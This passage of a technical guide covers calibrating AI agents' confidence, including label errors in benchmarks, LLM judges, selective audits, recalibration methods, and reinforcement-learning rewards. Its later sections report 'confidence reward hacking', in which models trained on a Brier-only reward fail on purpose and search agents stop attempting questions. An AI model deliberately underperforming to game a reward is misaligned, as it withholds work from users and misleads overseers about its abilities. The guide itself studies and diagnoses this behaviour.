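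The baseline must use the steps taken so far rather than the final length of the run, which isn't known while the agent is still working. On HotpotQA, adding the final length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. Logs of finished runs contain many facts that are unavailable during a run, and a predictor trained on them will perform better in testing than it can in use.

### When the tests are wrong

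Labels for a coding agent's work usually come from running tests, which can reject good work or accept bad work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark from which Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

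Some of the failures that Kaddour and colleagues recorded may therefore have been correct patches. As an extreme case, suppose 30 of their 100 tasks were broken and each caused a correct patch from every model to be marked as a failure. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 52% for Gemini 3 Pro and 57% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with the models' average after-run estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%. All three would still be overconfident, but Claude by only 4 points instead of 34. The real effect is surely smaller, since some broken tasks let bad patches pass, but it could be large enough to distort a correction fitted to these labels.

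*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Of the repairs, 223 changed only grading files, such as scripts that ran more tests than needed, so 66% isn't the share of wrong labels. In 141 tasks, though, the tests required something the instructions never stated. One task told the agent to fall back to a directory name, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". In another 34 tasks, the tests were too weak or checked incidental details. The tests for one of these accepted a cache that never stored or returned anything.

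The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. Whenever an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original solved the task from the new text alone, and the solution had to pass the hidden tests. Dan and colleagues also ran a simpler check, confirming that each task's known good solution passed and an empty one failed. A team building its own labelled set can use both checks.

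Even a benchmark whose tasks people have carefully screened can have many weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests for one such benchmark, the older SWE-bench Verified, and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (20%) failed.

Automatic checks of computer-use agents have similar problems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task and the checker missed it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. Wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, to five of 23 on each of WebArena and AssistantBench.

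The AssistantBench errors came from unavailable search engines and CAPTCHAs. Discarding such runs makes sense when comparing models, but a team that wants to predict whether its users will get an answer should count them as failures, because its users will run into CAPTCHAs too.

Reviewers can also raise false alarms about tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) checks each claim that a test is too strict by having a coding agent write a patch that follows the instructions but differs from the reference solution on the disputed detail. The test counts as faulty only if it rejects this patch.

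### Using a model as the judge

Where no test exists, a language model can judge from the record of a run whether the agent succeeded. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) chose the best judge using some sets of phone tasks, then tried it on a separate set. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. Judges missed successes when they relied too much on the last screenshot, or when a change, such as one to an internal setting, didn't show on the screen.

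An accuracy of 90% sounds good enough, but it distorts calibration at the high end. Suppose a judge rejects a share $a$ of successful runs and accepts a share $b$ of failed ones. A group of runs with true success rate $q$ will then appear to succeed at the rate

$$q_{\text{obs}}=q(1-a)+(1-q)b .$$

With $a=b=0.1$, a true rate of 98% appears as 88.4%. An agent that correctly states 98% would look almost 10 points overconfident, and a team that corrected for this would make its estimates worse. If people label a random sample of the same runs, the team can estimate $a$ and $b$ and solve for the true rate:

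$$q=\frac{q_{\text{obs}}-b}{1-a-b}.$$

This assumes that the judge's error rate doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, which may not be true, since a confident mistake is likely to come with a persuasive record. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, five judges with five kinds of prompt tried to spot runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on τ²-bench, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The paper recommends checking the run directly against the state of the environment when the stakes are high. A judge is better suited to what this check can't measure, such as whether the agent was polite or followed a procedure.

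### Splitting the runs by task

The team needs three separate sets of labelled runs, one to train a predictor, one to correct its scale or set a threshold, and one for the final test. All steps of a run, and all repeated runs of the same task, must go into the same set.

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score can be inflated when steps from the same task appear in both the training and test data. Its system lets a cheap computer-use agent work until its internal activations resemble those from its past failures more than those from its past successes, then hands the task to a stronger agent. In a preliminary check that split the data without regard to task, the score based on this comparison appeared to separate good steps from bad ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When each task was kept on one side of the split, the AUROC was 0.609 for one model and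 0.575 for another. Steps from one run share most of their context and, in this system, often a label, because each step is labelled with the outcome of its subgoal. A predictor could therefore match a step to its run and reuse a neighbouring step's label.

To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used cross-validation. They divided their reference tasks into ten groups, fitted the score on nine, applied it to the tenth, and repeated this until every task had a score from a version that wasn't fitted on it. They set the handover thresholds from these scores, refitted the score on all the reference tasks, and tested the system on 262 other tasks. Cross-validation lets a small team use every labelled run for both fitting and calibration.

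Sometimes the groups should be larger than a task. Bug reports from the same code repository share files and conventions, so if the agent will work on new repositories, the test set should contain repositories that are absent from the rest of the data. The same applies to new customers. If the team will fit the calibration on past runs and apply it to future ones, the test set should contain the most recent runs.

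Related runs also give less information than the same number of independent runs. If each task has $m$ runs whose outcomes have correlation $r$, then $n$ runs in total are worth about $n/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent ones when estimating a success rate. Lin and colleagues' 512 ALFWorld runs with Qwen3.5-9B covered 134 household games, or about 3.8 runs per game. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 210 independent runs. Because runs of the same game can be correlated, Lin and colleagues calculated their ALFWorld intervals by resampling whole games.

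### How many labels are enough

To estimate a success rate $p$ to within $w$ either way, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

independent runs. For a rate of 90% and a margin of 5 points this gives $3.84\times0.09/0.0025$, or about 138 runs. That is the number for a single bin, so a reliability diagram with five bins needs several hundred, and more still if the agent rarely uses some of them.

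A record without failures needs a different calculation. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-f)^n$. With 60 runs, this chance is still 5% when $f$ is 4.9%, so 60 perfect runs can't rule out a failure rate near 5%.

| What the team wants to show | Independent runs needed |
|---|---|
| A success rate near 90%, to within 5 points | 138 |
| A success rate near 50%, to within 5 points | 384 |
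| A success rate near 90%, to within 2 points | 864 |
| A failure rate below 5%, with no failures seen | 59 |
| A failure rate below 1%, with no failures seen | 299 |

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for models that predict illness. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk on the fitted curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. They cite rules of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it to estimate AUROC, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Collecting 200 successes takes about 900 runs for an agent that succeeds 22% of the time, and collecting 200 failures takes about 6,700 runs for one that succeeds 97% of the time. Riley and colleagues consider these rules only a starting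 point, because the number needed also depends on how the predictions are spread, and they provide software to calculate it for a specific case.

Correcting the scale of an agent's confidence scores can take far fewer labels than proving that the correction worked. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test, a correction fitted to 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three quarters of random splits, and one fitted to 200 almost always did, but neither improved how well the scores ranked the runs.

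Adding labels doesn't improve calibration steadily either. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a small classifier on growing shares of a dataset. The classifier's ECE was 9.6% with a tenth of the data and 4.1% with a fifth, but it varied about as much between repeated training runs as between training set sizes. Whatever the size of the training set, calibration therefore still has to be checked on fresh cases from the setting where the agent will work.

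### Outcomes that nobody checks

In ordinary use, a team learns the outcome of only some runs, because reviewers look at runs that seem doubtful and customers write in when something breaks. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, and it is common outside AI. A bank, for example, sees repayment only on the loans it grants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists cases from medical testing, hiring, policing and financial auditing.

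The resulting error can be large. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which reviewers audit every case with a score above 0.5 and almost none below it. The average outcome of the audited cases can then be up to 0.25 above or below the true average, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how outcomes vary with the score.

Checking only the flagged cases also misses every failure that wasn't flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited LinkedIn postings that a Qwen model had labelled, including postings the model hadn't flagged. Missed cases outnumbered false alarms by about 22 to 1 and caused 91% of the bias in the analysis that used the labels. Similarly, Dong and colleagues checked only recorded failures, so they can't estimate how many recorded successes were wrong.

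The remedy is to give every run some chance of a random audit, including those that look safe, and to record that chance. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, 800 with high confidence and 200 with low confidence. Reviewers check all 200 low-confidence runs and find 120 failures. They also check a random 80 of the others and find 8. The failure rate among the checked runs is 128 out of 280, or 46%, which describes the reviewers' workload and not the agent. To estimate the true rate, the team divides each failure by its chance of being audited:

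$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in\text{audited}}\frac{f_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $f_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that run $i$ had of an audit. Each failure among the high-confidence runs counts ten times, so the estimate is $(120+80)/1{,}000$, or 20%. It is still rough. Eight failures in 80 gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 19%, so the 800 high-confidence runs could contain anywhere from about 40 to 150 failures. If those failures are expensive, the team should audit more of the high-confidence runs.

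If the chance of an audit depends only on the agent's confidence, the audited runs at each confidence level are a fair sample of that level, and the team can plot them on a reliability diagram without weights. Runs that customers complain about aren't a fair sample, because failed runs are much more likely to produce complaints. Complaints can help the team find faults, but they shouldn't go into the calibration set as if they were random audits.

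When an agent hands a task to a person, the team learns how the person did but not whether the agent would have succeeded, and reviewing alone can't tell them. Lin and colleagues advise that, while measuring calibration, teams switch off any rule that stops or redirects the agent, or correct for its effect. Where a mistake would have serious consequences, the team can let the agent finish a random share of the deferred tasks in a sandbox, label the results, and use the person's work for the real task.

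## Fitting a correction to labelled outcomes

Once a team has labelled runs, it can use them to fit a recalibration map, which replaces the agent's stated confidence, such as 90%, with a figure based on the labelled outcomes. The agent itself doesn't change. Four methods are common, and they differ mainly in how many parameters they estimate from the labels. That determines how many labels they need and what kinds of error they can correct.

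### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

In histogram binning, the team divides the confidence scale into bins and finds the share of labelled runs in each bin that succeeded. That share becomes the corrected probability for every future run in the bin:

$$\theta_b=\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i\in b}y_i .$$

In the 200-run example, binning with one bin per stated value maps 90% to 50%, 70% to 40% and 50% to 30%. Each corrected figure is the success rate of its bin, so the ECE on these runs falls from 0.35 to zero.

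Small bins give erratic results. For example, a bin with three runs that all succeeded maps to 100%. Binning can also map a higher confidence to a lower probability. If 9 of the 20 runs rated 50% had succeeded instead of 6, binning would map 50% to 45% and 70% to 40%.

Isotonic regression rules this out by requiring that the corrected probability never falls as the stated confidence rises. Among all functions $f$ that meet this condition, it picks the one with the smallest squared error:

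$$\min_f \sum_i \bigl(y_i-f(c_i)\bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(c_i)\le f(c_j)\ \text{whenever}\ c_i\le c_j .$$

The usual algorithm starts with one group per stated value, in increasing order. If a group has a lower success rate than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and uses their combined success rate. It repeats this until no rate is lower than the one before it. In the altered example, it would merge the runs rated 50% and 70% into one group of 80 runs with 33 successes, and map both values to 41%. In the original example, the rates are already in order, so isotonic regression gives the same result as binning.

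When confidence takes many values, the merging also chooses the edges of the bins, which plain binning fixes in advance (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026). Isotonic regression can therefore fit a rising curve of any shape, but with little data it also fits the noise. It needs more than about 1,000 cases to match or beat Platt scaling, according to *Probability calibration*, a chapter in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn. The manual takes this figure from *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which tested how much data the two methods need.

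### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. The team first converts each stated confidence $c$ to log-odds $z$, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. A logistic function then turns them back into a probability $q$:

$$z=\ln\frac{c}{1-c},\qquad q=\sigma(az+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}} .$$

The team chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize the average log loss on the calibration set, where the loss for each run is $-[\,y\ln q+(1-y)\ln(1-q)\,]$. This is ordinary logistic regression with one input. The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the differences between confidences, and the intercept $b$ moves all the confidences up or down. For an already calibrated agent, the best values are $a=1$ and $b=0$, which leave its confidences unchanged.

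On the 200 runs, the fit gives $a=0.34$ and $b=-0.75$. The curve maps 90% to 50%, 70% to 39%, and 50% to 32%, close to the results of binning. It also corrects values that are missing from the calibration set, such as 80%, which it maps to 43%.

In exchange, the team has to assume a shape for the curve. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the logistic form works best when the scores for successes and the scores for failures are each normally distributed with the same variance, and it can fit poorly when one outcome is rare.

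Two practical problems are common with agents. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the team should limit the inputs, for example to between 1% and 99%. The slope can also become infinite if every success in a small calibration set has higher confidence than every failure. Platt's remedy, which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also describe, is to replace the labels 1 and 0 with

$$\frac{N_++1}{N_++2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{N_-+2},$$

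where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of successes and failures. With eight successes and two failures, the fit aims for 0.9 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0.

### Why temperature scaling often fails for agents

Temperature scaling drops the intercept and writes the slope as $1/T$, where the temperature $T$ is positive:

$$q=\sigma(z/T).$$

The team again chooses $T$ to minimize log loss. A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it away.

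No temperature can move a confidence across 50%, because dividing $z$ by a positive number never changes its sign, and $\sigma$ is above one half exactly when its input is positive. If an agent reports 70% confidence but succeeds 40% of the time, raising $T$ moves the corrected figure towards 50%, but it stays above 50% and so can't reach 40%. This agent is overconfident about success and underconfident about failure. As Flach notes in a tutorial on calibration, correcting this means moving all the probabilities in the same direction, which requires an intercept.

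The fit fails in the 200-run example. The log loss keeps falling as $T$ rises, so no finite temperature minimizes it, and the runs rated 90% and 70% both end up just above 50%. The Brier score approaches 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.2475 from always predicting the base rate.

Zhang and colleagues found the same limit on Humanity's Last Exam. When they used the average token probability in the agent's last step as its confidence, the ECE was 0.686, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.436. If confidence varied little between runs, the published errors imply that the agent answered about 10% of the questions correctly and that its scaled confidence averaged about 53%.

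Temperature scaling is well regarded because of its results on image classifiers, where it can lower confidence far below 50%. With $K$ possible labels, raising the temperature moves the confidence towards $1/K$, which is 1% for 100 labels. Guo and colleagues used it on a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories, and the ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. Binning reduced it to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. A generalization of Platt scaling with about 10,000 parameters overfitted the 5,000 calibration images and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Simple maps are useful for agents too, but an agent that states more than 50% confidence and usually fails needs a different one, because temperature scaling with only two outcomes can't bring that confidence below 50%.

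### Choosing a method

The label counts in this table are rough guides.

| Method | What it estimates | Labelled runs | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | A slope and an intercept | From a few dozen, preferably a few hundred | The usual choice for agents, especially with few labels |
| Temperature scaling | A slope | From a few dozen, preferably a few hundred | Confidence is on the correct side of 50% but too extreme or too cautious |
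| Histogram binning | One success rate per bin | About 100 or more per bin | The agent states only a few round values |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function | More than about 1,000 | There are many labels and a logistic curve fits badly |

A team with 200 labelled runs should normally start with Platt scaling. If the agent reports only three confidence values, the team can compare the result with that of binning, as in the example. A large disagreement in a bin with many runs suggests that the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

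### Why the ranking stays the same

The next table shows the example after each correction, measured on the same 200 runs that supplied the fit.

| Correction | 90% becomes | 70% becomes | 50% becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.370 | 0.567 |
| Temperature scaling, very large $T$ | just over 50% | just over 50% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.567 |
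| Platt scaling | 50% | 39% | 32% | 0.007 | 0.243 | 0.567 |
| Binning or isotonic regression | 50% | 40% | 30% | 0 | 0.243 | 0.567 |
| Always the base rate | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.5 |

The ECE is much better, but the AUROC doesn't change, because a strictly increasing map keeps the runs in the same order. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may raise or lower AUROC slightly, but it never reverses the order of two runs. Binning can reverse two groups, as in the altered example, though a reversal based on 20 runs is probably noise. Platt scaling reverses the whole ranking if the fitted slope is negative. A negative slope means that higher confidence went with more failures, and the team should find out why before using the score.

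Recalibration removes the reliability penalty in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score but adds no resolution. The score therefore falls only to 0.243, compared with 0.2475 for always stating the base rate. The team now knows that half of the agent's most confident runs fail, but it can't tell which runs those are. The Platt-scaled reviewer in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness.

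Any improvement in ranking has to come from the score that goes into the calibration map. In *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, Menon, Jiang and colleagues first train a model to rank cases well, then use isotonic regression to turn its scores into probabilities.

### Checking the map on fresh runs

Binning with one bin per stated value always gives an ECE of zero on the data used to fit it, even if that data is pure noise, so the ECE of zero in the example is no evidence that binning worked.

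Suppose the true success rates are 50%, 40% and 30%. Rates measured from samples of 120, 60 and 20 runs would have standard errors of about 5, 6 and 10 percentage points. A map fitted to one such sample will miss the true rates by about 4.5 points on average, weighted by bin size. Its expected Brier score on new runs is about 0.247, compared with 0.249 for a base rate estimated from the same sample, so roughly half of the map's small advantage over the base rate disappears.

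Only runs left out of the fit can reveal this loss, and they have sampling error too. Even a perfect map would have a measured ECE of about 0.045 on 200 fresh runs with these rates, so a value of 0.05 doesn't show that the correction failed.

According to the scikit-learn documentation, a map fitted to the predictor's own training runs will give probabilities too close to 0 and 1, because the predictor performs better on those runs than on new ones.

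### Using the whole run as input

A map that takes one stated number can't recover information that the number lacks. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, replaces that number with a description of the whole run:

1. While the agent works, the system records the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote at each step.
2. After the run, the system computes 48 features from this record. Nineteen describe how confidence changes between steps, such as the largest drop or the difference between the first and last step. Fourteen describe the first and last steps themselves. Ten measure how steady token confidence is across the run, and five count steps and tokens.
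3. A logistic regression combines the features $x$ into one probability, $\sigma(w^\top x+b)$. Training minimizes log loss plus a penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting.
4. The system applies the fitted weights to new runs.

The ridge version of the penalty, $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$, keeps all 48 features but shrinks their weights. The lasso version, $\lambda\sum_j\lvert w_j\rvert$, sets many weights to exactly zero, which drops those features. This does little harm, partly because four of the 48 features duplicate others under different names, according to the published definitions.

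Since the features include the last step and the total number of steps, the method works only on finished runs. It also needs access to token probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested it by five-fold cross-validation on up to 500 tasks from each of eight benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the answers, and its labels matched those of human experts 90–95% of the time on a checked subset. The results below are for the lasso version.

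| Benchmark | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 | 15.2 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 | 14.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 | 13.8 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 | 7.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 | 23.4 |
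| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 | 4.8 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 | 15.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 | 8.2 |

Humanity's Last Exam has the best ECE in the table but the worst AUROC. Always stating a 10% chance of success on that benchmark would give a Brier score of about 0.09 if the agent's success rate was near 10%. The method scored 0.090, so most of its improvement there probably came from learning that the agent nearly always fails. StrategyQA also combines a low ECE with a modest AUROC.

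The method ranked runs better than simpler signals did. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.752, compared with 0.655 for stated confidence and 0.699 for token probabilities in the last step. On GPQA the figures were 0.706, 0.593 and 0.614. The gains in ECE are harder to interpret, because the simpler signals received only temperature scaling. On SimpleQA, where temperature scaling's limit at 50% mattered less, temperature-scaled token probabilities had an ECE of 0.071, almost the same as the new method's 0.068. A fairer test would give the simpler signals Platt scaling. Choosing the penalty strength by average performance across the folds may also make the reported results slightly too good.

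#### How much data and how many features

The small logistic regression suits small datasets. On SimpleQA, Zhang and colleagues compared it with five models that were more flexible, training each on 100 to 400 runs. These included two neural networks that read the raw sequence of token probabilities and a boosted-tree model that used the 48 features. Across these sizes, the logistic regression had lower average error and varied much less between training samples.

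Pooling 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks gave an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. The pooled runs mix easy mathematics problems with very hard exam questions, so a predictor can score well by identifying the type of task. The five counts of steps and tokens alone reached 0.783. The higher AUROC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more data improved the ranking. A team that will use the score on one type of task should measure AUROC within that type.

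Combining signals can also add very little. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, combined up to six scores by logistic regression in tests of question answering, classification and data extraction, and found only marginal gains in AUROC on separate data. Those tasks involved single answers, so they lacked the changes between steps that Zhang and colleagues use.

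#### Applying a fitted model to other tasks

A model trained on SimpleQA was slightly better calibrated on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082 and nearly equal AUROCs. But a model trained on MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, against 0.031 for one trained directly on that benchmark. It still ranked outcomes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644. The calibration error was large because the agent succeeded much less often on the new tasks. Refitting the intercept on a modest number of labels from those tasks might have removed most of it.

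Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks that did not include GAIA, then applied it to GAIA's 165 tasks.

| Method on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| General calibrator, lasso version | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| Direct training on GAIA, lasso version | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

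The general calibrator had the best ECE, but direct training had the better Brier score and AUROC. A Brier score of 0.245 is only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from stating 50% for every task. For a team without labels, the general calibrator is a clear improvement on raw token probabilities. On these results, a team that has labels for its own tasks has little reason to prefer it to direct training.

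### Calibrating a risk score

The same methods work for a risk score if the label 1 means failure or harm. Platt scaling is convenient here because its input can be any number, so a team can put a grade of "7 out of 10" into the logistic regression without treating it as a probability.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, calibrated a risk score for a monitor that inspects an agent's plan before any tool runs. A logistic regression estimates the risk from nine features, including the number of steps, the total cost, and whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something. The monitor also applies fixed safety rules. If a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the monitor blocks it when the risk is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. This threshold is easier to interpret if the score is a calibrated probability.

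Hossain and colleagues fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to 60 plans and reported these results on 128 synthetic test plans:

| Risk score | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

They chose Platt scaling partly because they say it had the lowest ECE, although their own table lists a slightly lower one for isotonic regression. The difference of 0.001 on 128 plans is too small to matter. Their other reason, that 60 cases are too few to trust isotonic regression, is sound.

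More seriously, the reported Brier score of 0.041 is inconsistent with a separate test on the same 128 plans. In that test, the calibrated score used alone with a threshold of 0.70 missed 64 of 103 unsafe plans. Each missed plan had a risk below 0.70 and therefore a squared error above 0.09, so these misses alone would make the Brier score at least 0.045. The two results therefore can't describe the same scores and labels. The reported training, validation and test set sizes also add up to 491 plans, although the benchmark has 428.

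Even if the calibration figures are correct, they may not hold for real agents, because all the plans came from nine templates. Before relying on a threshold of 0.75, a team would need to check the calibrated score on its own agent's plans, including plans for kinds of task not in the calibration set.

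## Training the agent itself to state calibrated confidence

A fitted correction rescales the confidence an agent already states, so it can't improve how well that confidence ranks runs. The alternative is to use reinforcement learning to train the agent to state better confidence estimates. The model makes many attempts, a reward scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The team needs labelled outcomes, often thousands, and must be able to train the model.

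Most reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks rewards only correct answers, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident even though its accuracy improved.

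### A reward that favours the true probability

The simplest reward for calibration is one minus the Brier penalty:

$$r=1-(c-Y)^2 .$$

Because the Brier score is proper, the expected reward is highest when the agent states its true chance of success, $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2 .$$

When the chance of success is 30%, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.79, while stating 90% gives 0.43. A reward based on the absolute error, $1-\lvert c-Y\rvert$, doesn't favor stating the true probability. At $p=0.3$ its expected value is $0.7-0.4c$, which is highest when the agent states 0%.

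The agent can reduce the term $p(1-p)$ to zero by failing on purpose. On a question it would get right half the time, an honest attempt with 50% confidence gets a reward of 0.75, but a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets.

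*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding a point for a correct answer. Its method, RLCR, uses the reward $Y-(c-Y)^2$. An agent that states its true probability $p$ of being correct then receives $p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the agent can't increase its average reward by failing on purpose.

If the Brier penalty is weighted too heavily, an agent can earn more by failing deliberately. At a weight of 2, an honest agent earns $2p^2-p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, while a deliberate failure earns zero. Tan and colleagues tested weights of 1 and 2 on HotpotQA questions with some of the source documents removed. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21% with a correctness-only reward, 20% with a weight of 1 and 10% with a weight of 2. A weight of 2 also reduced accuracy to zero on one set of mathematics problems but had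 almost no effect on another, so a model doesn't always learn to fail deliberately.

### Results on single answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six datasets not used in training. They also trained a second model of the same size to predict whether answers from the model trained only for correctness were right.

| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets |
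|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only reward, plus second model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR was only slightly less accurate on HotpotQA than the model trained with the correctness-only reward (62.1% against 63.0%). The second model came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, and in a separate experiment on mathematics it ranked answers better than RLCR did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67) with the same ECE. RLCR's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar questions. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself, since prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

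Later work found that adding the two rewards together can hurt accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is overconfident, updates that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, so the calibration reward discourages those updates. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes the best policy under the combined reward, not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues therefore reward the reasoning text for correctness and the confidence number for calibration. On five mathematics benchmarks, this lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as correctness-only training.

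Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, reward a gap in confidence instead of a match with the outcome. Their method, RLCM, has four steps:

1. It cuts the model's reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer from each one several times. The share of correct answers estimates how promising the reasoning is at that point.
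2. A small probe learns to predict that share from the model's internal activations.
3. The calibration reward is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the answers were correct, minus its average at the other points.
4. Training adds this to the reward for a correct final answer.

On five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM had an average ECE of 0.091, compared with 0.130 for correctness-only training and 0.189 for RLCR. Average accuracy was between 61% and 62% for all three. This comparison gives RLCM an advantage, because its confidence came from a probe trained on labelled answers, while RLCR's came from the model's text. In a fairer test where every variant used the same probe, ECE on AIME 2024 was 0.224 with a Brier reward on the final answer alone, 0.064 with a Brier reward at the intermediate points, and 0.061 with the margin reward. Most of the gain therefore came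 from checking the reasoning at several points rather than from the choice of reward.

### Results on agents that use tools

RLCR's reward worked less well when Xuan and colleagues applied it to small search agents. These are their results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
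| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR's ECE and AUROC look excellent, but its accuracy fell by almost half. The published figures match those of an agent that states only 0% or 100% confidence, states 100% on 31% of the questions, gets 71% of those right, and gets every other question wrong. RLCR's AUROC is probably high because the agent had stopped trying to answer many of the questions.

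The reward gives an agent little reason to attempt hard questions. An agent that honestly states its chance of success $p$ has an expected reward of $p^2$, so raising that chance from zero to 10% adds only 0.01. An agent that always states 0% confidence earns zero whether its answer is right or wrong.

Xuan and colleagues' alternative gives a correct answer a reward of $1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr)$ and a wrong one $-\beta_2c^2$, so a correct answer always earns at least one point more than a wrong one. The two weights must be equal for the expected reward to be highest when the stated confidence $c$ matches the true probability $p$ of being correct. With both weights equal to $\beta$, an agent that reports $c=p$ earns $p+\beta p^2$ on average, so attempting a hard question with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of at least 0.1. Training with this reward preserved the agent's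 accuracy, but its ECE was still 0.303, a large error that a fitted correction would need to remove.

With a code interpreter, the same reward reduced ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the much harder AIME 2024.

### Training confidence in the whole run

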